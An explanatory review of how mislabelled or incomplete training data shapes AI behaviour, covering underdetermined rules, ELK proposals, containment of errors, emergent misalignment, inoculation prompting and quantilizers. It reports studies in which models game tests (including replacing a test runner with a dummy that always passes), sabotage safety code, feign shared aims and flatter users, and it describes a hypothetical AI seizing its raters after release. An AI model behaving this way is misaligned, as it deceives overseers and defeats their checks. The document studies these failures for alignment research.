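Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. When every solution in a mathematics training set was wrong, two unsupervised methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, which the researchers had not expected. The same methods did much worse when every solution was right.

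The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score right solutions high, wrong ones low and opinions in between. The measure was the share of total variance in scores that came from within the mathematics problems, with both kinds of statement weighted equally. This share would be 50 per cent if a method scored opinions the same way as mathematics, and close to 100 per cent if it scored all the opinions in the middle. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the solutions well.

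Canavan and colleagues hoped to fix these failures by combining easy labels with unsupervised search, or by pooling many candidate patterns in case one of them corresponded to truth. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

The tests gave unsupervised methods an advantage they would not have if a developer lacked correct labels. These methods can separate two groups of claims without revealing which group is true, so the researchers picked whichever interpretation better matched the correct labels. On the other hand, they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they did not let the models reason before answering. Some of the mixtures were also unrealistic, as they acknowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how often these failures would occur in practice.

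They worry most that such a failure could go undetected. A developer might use one of these methods to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The developer would have no correct labels to test the method against, and good results on school mathematics would give false assurance.

### Why perfect labels leave the rule open

Even when every label is right, the labels can also fit a rule that nobody intended, and no amount of the same kind of data can solve this problem. Suppose a company trains a model to decide which invoices to pay, using 2,000 invoices that three accountants have checked. The company wants the model to pay for things the company ordered, but the rule "pay if the invoice carries one of our order numbers" gives the same verdict on every invoice in the set.

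| Invoice | Number in the trusted set | "Pay if we ordered it" | "Pay if it has our order number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real order, with its number | 1,800 | Pay | Pay |
| No such order, no valid number | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No such order, number copied from a real one | 0 | Refuse | Pay |

In an idealised account of learning, the odds between two rules after training are

odds before training × (probability of the labels under one rule / probability under the other).

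Both rules predict all 2,000 labels perfectly, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Two million invoices of the same kinds would not change them either. If the company then used the model as a verifier and rewarded another system for getting invoices paid, that system could exploit an error in the model by copying an order number, even though no invoice was mislabelled.

Wentworth makes the same point about people's happiness. If the raters are omniscient, high ratings and happy humans always go together in training, so the data don't determine whether the AI ends up wanting happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans. That depends on other influences, such as which goal is simpler to learn. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth thinks imperfect raters make things worse, because their ratings favour the wrong goal.

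Tyre wonders whether enough examples could remove every important difference between the concept an AI learns and the intended one. After seeing a trillion descriptions of happy people, an AI might still count computer emulations of people as people, which Tyre would not mind. But it would be horrifying if the AI also counted figures that act happy but feel nothing. Which of these differences remain depends on whether the examples vary in the respects that matter, not on how many there are.

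Narrow sets tend to lack that variety because of how people choose them. The accountants would naturally keep the invoices on which all three agreed immediately and drop the ones they argued about. An invoice with a real order number but no matching delivery is the kind people argue about. So the filter that makes the labels trustworthy also removes the cases that would distinguish the two rules.

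Choosing the trusted set also relies on the same judgement whose reliability is in doubt. If a copied number fools all three accountants, they agree at once, and the invoice enters the set with a wrong label. Kohli's AI judges and the people in Recchia's experiment showed that agreement and confidence are imperfect guides to which labels deserve trust.

A developer also cannot measure whether the right rule has carried over to tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not measure honesty well, an agent could become excellent at predicting their results and learn little about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict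 what will carry over or better methods of judging the real task. Better judging methods would reduce the need for a narrow trusted set.

### Whether pretraining favours the intended rule

If the labels fit two rules equally well, which one the model learns depends on which it favored before training on them, and that may be the intended rule. A model that has read millions of pages about orders, deliveries and fraud probably has some grasp of what it means to have ordered something, so it might learn "Pay if we ordered it" more readily than the other rule. Hase and colleagues found that ten easy questions improved models' answers to hard ones, which would be unlikely if models usually learned a rule that held only for easy questions. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes also fits this view.

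The experiments by Canavan and colleagues show the limits of this reply. Pretraining favoured whatever was most salient to the model, which was sometimes truth and sometimes politics or a professor's opinion. Making the question explicit in the prompt often did not change this. A developer who relies on pretraining therefore has to know what else in the data is salient to the model, and for tasks beyond human ability, people may be unable to see the competing feature.

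An AI can also have a concept without acting on it. Wentworth expects an AI to form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labels, but not necessarily to pursue it. Tyre replies that a young system, which has no detailed picture of its raters, would find "don't hurt people" much easier to learn than "do whatever the rating process will approve", and that the simpler lesson might persist. Tyre also acknowledges that this requires just the right amount of generalisation. A system that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but not learn the same about birch-handled ones, while one that generalises too far would learn only to predict the ratings.

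Developers could try to improve the odds by training on more than labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals of this kind for its example of the diamond in the vault, all meant to favour an honest reporter over the human simulator. One idea was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers. A series of thieves might each raise a screen in front of the camera to show a false picture of the diamond, each faster than the last. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" though almost nothing about the theft has changed, while the honest reporter still answers "stolen".

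The counterexample is an AI that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the AI's internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the penalty could fall on the honest reporter. Another proposal rewarded answers that helped a second AI, but a dishonest reporter could earn the reward by hiding useful information in its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 prizes for ideas that overcame all the counterexamples it had published, and then described new counterexamples. Some of these ideas might still work in practice, but nobody had found one that selects the honest rule regardless of how the AI works internally.

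### Widening the set on purpose

A more practical reply is to broaden the training set. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, but a network trained on three to five prongs may well fail on two or six, which even people may not be sure are forks. The remedy is to include such edge cases and think carefully about the right label for each.

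For an AI assistant, the edge cases would be decisions that rarely come up in ordinary use. A user might argue that the assistant must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The assistant might encounter a clever argument that its real goal is not the one its developer gave it. Or it might realise that it could steer the people around it towards a world most of them would prefer. The essay recommends training on many variations of such scenarios, changing irrelevant details each time, and suggests that including even a small proportion of them could help, with little downside.

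The invoices show how much a few well-chosen cases can do. Suppose the company adds 20 invoices with copied numbers and labels them correctly. The order-number rule is now wrong on 20 of 2,020 labels. At best it can give each of its verdicts a probability of about 99 per cent, for a total penalty of

2,000 × (−ln 0.990) + 20 × (−ln 0.0099) ≈ 20 + 92 = 112,

or about 162 bits. The first 2,000 invoices contributed nothing against this rule, and the next 20 are enough to outweigh it unless the intended rule takes at least 162 more bits to describe. Labelling them would take longer, because somebody might have to ring each supplier, but 20 phone calls are manageable.

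This works because somebody thought of copied numbers. Many other rules also fit the original set, perhaps "pay any supplier we have paid before", and each needs its own test case. Random sampling can rule out rules that nobody has thought of. A standard result in learning theory considers R candidate rules and n examples drawn at random from the cases the model will meet. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples is wrong on at most a share

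(ln R + ln(1/δ)) / n

of those cases. With a million candidate rules, 2,000 invoices and 95 per cent confidence, the share is about 0.8 per cent. But the accountants' invoices were not a random sample, since they had dropped the disputed ones, so the guarantee does not cover those. Even with a random sample, the remaining 0.8 per cent could include every fraud.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends this kind of theory from examples to whole requirements. Each requirement has its own scoring method, kind of example and standard for an acceptable score, and the theory concerns how many requirements a learner must see to do well on the rest of the family. This is closer to what a developer needs to know. But any guarantee depends on how well the family represents what the designers intended, and on assumptions about how the requirements seen in training relate to those left out. If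 the family contains only requirements that people can easily check, the theory gives no assurance about requirements that are harder to check.

Reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them checkable, may not help models much with tasks that people judge badly. Some people expect it to make models good at those tasks too, and cite models that already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing quite reliably, so models probably learned it from feedback on similar tasks. Their writing ability is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the feedback itself is misleading. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to use, because developers can keep training a model on the cases it encounters in use.

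Edge cases are also the hardest cases to label, so each expansion of the training data to include more of them gives up some of the trust in the labels that justified the plan. The company can check some labels by calling a supplier, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI should ever override people for their own good. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a further danger in training a model to reach the approved conclusions about its own goals. If the rest of its training has rewarded something else, such as seeking power, those conclusions are in effect a lie, and a system that reasons well enough may eventually notice.

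## Accepting distortions that stay contained

Some labels will probably still be wrong however carefully a developer widens a training set. The developer might accept these errors if each one did harm only where it occurred. Suppose people rate a chatbot's advice on ten subjects and consistently overrate its advice on wine. If the chatbot learns to recommend overpriced bottles but still gives good advice on the other nine subjects, most companies would happily release it.

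In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discussed Yudkowsky's argument about raters' errors. Tyre accepted that a reward model learned from human ratings would be wrong in some places and that people would lose something there. He asked why they should lose more than that, and why Yudkowsky expected the result to be lethal.

### Why "roughly right" has to mean everywhere

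Wentworth replied that "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are only slightly off. Wentworth thinks that in many situations people's ratings are far from what they want. Small errors would be harmless, but the reward model has to be roughly right in every situation the system might reach.

A short proof shows why this matters. Suppose the learned score a(x) never differs from the true reward f(x) by more than C. The system picks the output x′ with the highest learned score, while x* is the output that is really best. Then

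f(x′) ≥ a(x′) − C ≥ a(x*) − C ≥ f(x*) − 2C.

If every score is within one point of the truth, the option the system chooses is at most two points worse than the best one, however long it searches. A low average error doesn't guarantee this, as in the case of the reward model that favoured dangerous instructions with cat emojis.

Wentworth allowed one exception, that a reward model can be badly wrong about terrible outcomes as long as it still scores them very low. Tyre added that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but accepted that a powerful AI would bring about situations nobody can foresee.

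Tyre was less sure that gross errors in strange places are the whole problem. At 20, Tyre measured progress by pages read per day and drifted towards lighter books, so that measure failed in ordinary life. Wentworth's examples of poor ratings are just as ordinary. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95 per cent of the day queuing and remember it as 30 per cent. Mistakes like these do some harm, but they don't explain how anyone would die.

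Wentworth described an AI that training has left aiming for high ratings. It might lock its raters into suits that press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objected that training would punish any such behaviour. Wentworth answered that an AI in a simulation might leave the simulated raters alone because real people outside would mark it down. Once released, it could seize the real raters, and its aim of getting high ratings would then favour doing so.

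Tyre and Wentworth left several points unresolved. Tyre expected training to reward a mixture of looking good and being good, and thought some of the second would probably survive. Wentworth's story also depends on the AI planning towards a single aim. Wentworth thinks general intelligence largely consists of such planning, while Tyre pointed out that GPT-4 was fairly general and probably closer to a collection of rules of thumb. Tyre also noted that evolution gave people a concern for status that still guides them in careers that didn't exist when it evolved, so a crude process can sometimes instil an aim that carries over well to new circumstances. Tyre concluded that the argument was a good guess about superintelligence rather than a settled conclusion.

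Someone who relies on containment has to answer this argument by claiming that each error does limited harm, that the system's behaviour does not move towards the errors, and that a fault learned in one place does not spread to others.

### Whether each error does limited harm

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano described the most favourable setting. A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The chatbot's wine advice meets this definition, but a situation is not low-stakes if the system could corrupt its own training or seize resources before anyone retrained it.

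In this setting, a developer can let the system make mistakes and learn from them. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before the system learns from one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose ρ is £10, k is 100 and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the loss is at most £1 million, or £1 per decision. After ten billion, it is at most £100 million, or 1p per decision. The average loss keeps falling because the system keeps adapting to the cases that arise.

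To justify the goal, Christiano defines the value of a decision as what people can expect if the system makes that decision and behaves well from then on. The total loss is then the sum of the losses at each step, and standard results on learning from a stream of examples limit how fast that sum can grow. Those results require a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks don't have, so Christiano relies on an informal argument that neural networks will behave similarly.

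However, the argument assumes that the developer can score every decision correctly. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and wrong labels are part of that problem. Retraining on more labels from the same mistaken raters will not correct their mistakes. If a labelling error costs £10 on 1 per cent of decisions, the loss averages 10p per decision for as long as the error lasts, and reaches £1 billion after ten billion decisions.

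Small losses can also add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand what an AI is doing, the situation could still deteriorate one step at a time. A later reader of the essay thought existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem. That may be true where people can judge the results, but those techniques do not help with results people judge wrongly.

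### Whether behaviour moves towards the errors

The experiments with faulty verifiers showed policies moving towards errors that increase their reward. Still, selecting strongly for a faulty score is not always harmful. One reader of the Tyre and Wentworth dialogue described theorems about a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If large errors are rare enough compared with large true values, selecting ever harder for U also selects for V.

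Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and errors follow a separate one with a standard deviation of 0.5. An output that scores 5 then has an expected true value of 5/(1 + 0.5²), or 4. The expected error is a fifth of the score, whether an output scores 5 or 50.

Suppose that the score is exact, except that one output in a million gets 20 extra points by mistake. Correctly scored outputs almost never score above 6, so nearly every output that scores above 15 does so because of the error, and its true value is only average. A search through 1,000 outputs has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of these outputs, and a search through a million has a 63 per cent chance. The error therefore rarely affects short searches, but when a search does include one of these outputs, it will almost certainly have the highest score.

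Another reader objected that the helpful theorems treat the error as independent of the true value. In the classic failures, the score tracks the true value in familiar cases but is almost unrelated to it elsewhere. A developer would need to know how large the rarest errors are to tell which situation applies, and a sample of ordinary outputs reveals little about their size.

Gains in performance can also hide the movement. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that had to answer questions and report whether their answers were right. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report success whether or not they were right. In this and three similar set-ups, the cheating often increased while the models got better at the task.

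### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

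Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Someone who favours containment can point out that the fault lasted only days and that OpenAI could undo it by restoring an earlier version, which is how Christiano's setting is supposed to work. But the correction came from users and journalists who noticed the flattery and complained, not from the ratings. If the new version had misled people in a way they liked and did not notice, the ratings would have given OpenAI no reason to withdraw it. Even in those few days, the model talked to a very large number of people, some of whom were making serious decisions.

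### Whether a fault spreads

Training a model to give bad answers on one subject can change its behaviour on others, contrary to what the wine example assumes. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o to imitate answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security holes and did not warn of them. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selection of open questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

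One comparison model imitated secure code, and another imitated the same insecure code but in reply to users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the content of the code apparently mattered less than what writing it implied about the assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight produced broad misalignment. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so the errors auditors miss are not necessarily harmless.

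The effect also occurs without imitation. The same team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with an AI judge that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, but it still became misaligned in many of the domains tested. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

That fits the team's explanation. A language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including toxic and sarcastic ones. Strengthening one of those characters is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but the same character also gives bad advice on other subjects, such as banks. The team found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that matched a toxic character. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of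 Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

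Developers rarely train models to give bad advice on purpose. They are much more likely to reward cheating by accident, so it matters more whether reward hacking spreads. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate more than a thousand short conversations in which an assistant exploited a flawed way of scoring its work. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also cheated on new tasks, including in more realistic settings and in more blatant ways, and some of the models, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

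In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to real training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

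*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models, because outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's model or environments. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat at most settings. But the broader misconduct was inconsistent, and its average rate over six tests was 6.4 per cent in the worst of these runs.

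In another version, the models learned about the cheats from documents. The average then reached 12.8 per cent for one small model, mostly because of a single test in which the model could frame a colleague for its own benefit. It did so 65 per cent of the time, and a second run with the same recipe gave 39 per cent. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so cheating does not explain all of the misalignment.

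*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. It used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. Misconduct on the paper's other evaluations rose just as the model started to cheat, and there was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

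### Where spread was weak

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, in a more varied set of coding environments, without telling them in advance how to cheat. Both learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. However, both models had failure rates of about zero on MacDiarmid's six tests, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

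They also tried to provoke misalignment by telling GPT-OSS, partway through training, that cheating was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The model briefly cheated less and then went back to cheating, but its behaviour elsewhere did not change.

The choice of model does not fully explain this, since both models became broadly misaligned when they imitated bad examples, as in Betley's experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied environments may teach a model a collection of tricks rather than a single identity as a cheat. They also did not use documents about reward hacking, which may link cheating with a malicious character. Another possibility is that their training was too weak. Even in these models, the cheating was only partly contained, since it carried over to a chess test and to other tasks unlike those in training. IBM Research reports similar transfer and found that a model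 trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also report results suggesting that distortions stay contained. They trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as bad mathematics answers and insecure functions from public code. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Deliberately wrong examples written by a model had a much larger effect, perhaps because honest human mistakes do not suggest a malicious author. This is reassuring about ordinary labelling errors, but GPT-4o was trained by imitation and had no opportunity to search for mistakes to exploit.

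The proportion of bad examples also mattered. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of a set of health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples were bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and 120 examples of good health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

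Two results in the same paper are reasons not to rely on that score. The feature for the toxic character grew stronger when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the score was still zero. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems also scored zero, yet they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before.

### Telling the model that the fault is allowed

If a fault spreads because of what it implies about the assistant, a developer could change what it implies. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a statement to the training prompt that the behaviour is acceptable, then removes it before release. For the arithmetic checker with a tolerance, the statement might be that near misses count as correct. A policy that answers 20,001 is then following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character.

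MacDiarmid's team found that this cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost constantly in training. Jose and Stastny confirmed the result in their own environment, where inoculated models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated. When Golechha and colleagues tried it, the prompt that asked the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment of the prompts they tested, but they agreed with a reader that their results were too noisy to conclude much from.

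Jose and Stastny then asked whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, before training that the developer might not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Every run with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, and every run without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A developer who had only questioned the model about its beliefs would have expected the documents to reduce misalignment.

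A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did shape what the model learned from cheating. Jose and Stastny infer that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. They tested only one model in one environment. A larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

### Faults that remain behind a cue

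Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Conditional misalignment* that some remedies hide emergent misalignment rather than remove it. They tested models on the usual questions, then again with a cue resembling the bad training examples. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
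| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The result in the last row revises Betley's earlier finding that a legitimate reason for the code prevented the problem. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were good recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

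Inoculation also left cues that could trigger the behaviour it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that together matched Hitler's biography. To inoculate a model, they trained it under a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, models said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most runs. But the rate was close to 100 per cent when the test included the inoculation prompt, and it was also substantial under a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

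Most of these experiments trained models to imitate answers written by another model. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which may reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own outputs, milder cues triggered no misalignment, and the inoculation prompt triggered it in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's outputs. In a similar test, training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs did not help. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, since they often lower the rate of misalignment even when the cue is present.

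### Changing the context or the part that learns

Recontextualisation is closely related to inoculation but uses different prompts for generating answers and for training on them. The policy writes its answers under a prompt that forbids cheating, so it cheats less. Training then pairs those answers with a prompt that allows cheating, so any cheating that remains appears to comply with the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that labels each example with how it was evaluated. Inoculation tries to stop the flawed reward from affecting later behaviour, whereas these labels are meant to teach the model how behaviour should differ under weak and strong evaluation, so that it can extend the pattern. The only evidence for this method so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

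Other researchers intervene on the model's internal activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews two attempts to penalise activity linked to bad characters during training. One stopped working by the second pass through the data, and the other failed because training produced a different representation of the same trait. Projecting out the relevant directions entirely worked better, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass. However, this method requires knowing which directions to remove.

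Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a developer choose in advance where a network will store a fault. Normally, every training example can change the whole network. With gradient routing, the developer multiplies each example's changes by a mask of ones and zeros, so suspect examples alter only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part. If the wine ratings were suspect, the chatbot's learned preference for overpriced bottles would be stored in a few components that the developer could remove.

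This could help even when the developer can identify only some of the bad examples. Cloud's team found that the chosen part of the network tended to become responsible for the behaviour in general, so unmarked examples affected that part too. But their tests used small models, and somebody still had to recognise the fault well enough to mark some examples of it. An error that nobody suspects would change the whole network, as in ordinary training.

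### What a developer would have to show in advance

Before relying on containment, a developer would have to show how much harm one bad output can do and how many the system could produce before anyone noticed. That calculation requires a source of correction other than the labels, such as the complaints about GPT-4o. The developer would also have to measure the fault in a policy trained for as long as the real one.

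Evidence about whether a distortion spreads would have to come from the same kind of model and training. GPT-OSS-120b became misaligned when it imitated bad examples, but not when it learned to cheat in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. Several runs would be necessary, because two runs of the same recipe differed considerably in Golechha's tests. The tests would also have to include agentic tasks, because MacDiarmid's model misbehaved on them after it had learned to behave in chat.

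Distortions that appear only in response to a cue are the hardest to test for. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when a cue is present and never otherwise, and the cue appears in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who knows the cue needs about 12 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem, while one who samples ordinary conversations needs about 134,000. The cue depends on what the bad examples had in common, so a tester who does not know which labels are wrong will not know which cues to try.

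A developer who knows that the wine ratings are wrong can do all of this by asking the chatbot about wine, restaurants and gifts, checking whether it has become dishonest about money, and limiting what it can buy. But that developer could often correct the ratings instead, so containment is most useful for known faults that are expensive to fix. A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong but doesn't know which ones can show very little of what containment requires.

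## Training methods that limit the harm of unknown errors

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong, but doesn't know which, can still limit the harm any error does. The methods in this section do this without finding or correcting errors, but each depends on an assumption, such as that the starting policy already behaves acceptably or that the true reward has a simple mathematical form.

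### Surviving a few errors at the worst moments

In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Paul Christiano proposed building learning systems that survive a small number of errors even if an adversary chooses when they happen. Theory can sometimes limit the total number of mistakes a learning system makes, but not their timing. Christiano settled on this aim because he thought it unrealistic either to give up learning from examples or to understand it well enough to control the mistakes.

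One of Christiano's own proposals failed this test. Suppose people ask an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. They check the answer by asking the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and reward the first answer if all three are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat the process until the question concerns a single number, which a person can check. If the AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime and adjusts its answers about larger ranges to match, every consistency check succeeds even though the original answer is wrong. The person discovers the mistake only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which happens one time in 8,000.

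A low limit on errors can also allow many bad decisions. If people check 1 per cent of a system's decisions, it will make, on average, 100 bad ones for each one they correct. A limit of ten corrected errors therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

Christiano counts an output as an error only if it earns less reward than it could have. If the labeller approves a bad output, the system can repeat it indefinitely without making an error in this sense. Limiting the learner's mistakes therefore does not limit the labeller's, which need a different kind of guarantee.

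### Choosing at random from the best outputs

Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

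Let D(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. So for every output,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that output a does and the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

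expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

Suppose the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. If a disaster does 1 unit of harm and everything else does none, the base distribution causes one disaster in 10,000 outputs and the quantilizer at most one in 100. The quantilizer reaches that limit only if every disaster ranks in the top 1 per cent.

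The derivation holds even if the scores are wrong. In the earlier example, a reward model gave its highest score to dangerous instructions with cat emojis, which made up 0.01 per cent of the data. A policy that maximised the score always produced them. If the base distribution has the same proportions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces them 1 per cent of the time, however high the mistaken score is.

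A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible with this guarantee. Any method that limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever outputs are harmful, must do so even when a single output causes all the harm. It therefore cannot make any output more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. A quantilizer maximizes the average score within that limit by making the highest-scoring outputs 1/q times as likely.

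### What a quantilizer gives up

The same limit applies to good outputs. If the base distribution solves a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most one time in 10,000. Reducing q raises the average score only slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of outputs average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01 per cent average 3.96. Reducing q from 0.01 to 0.0001 also raises the limit on the probability of harm in the example from 0.01 to 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

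The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular outputs in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance under the base distribution. The pair occurs one time in 10,000. A system that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01 could produce both every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others.

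The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that the score leaves out harms but not large benefits. Suppose half of the base outputs do hidden good worth 1 and half do hidden harm worth 1. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could select only the harmful half. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising the score.

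Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty scores. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and a policy trained on that score leaned until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human attempts. In all three games, they did better by the true reward than policies trained to maximise the faulty score. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than a policy that imitated all the attempts, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than such a policy.

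*When to use quantilization* adds that the method is worthwhile only if a modest improvement on human performance is enough and scores rise steeply enough to justify using it instead of imitation.

### Where a trusted base distribution would come from

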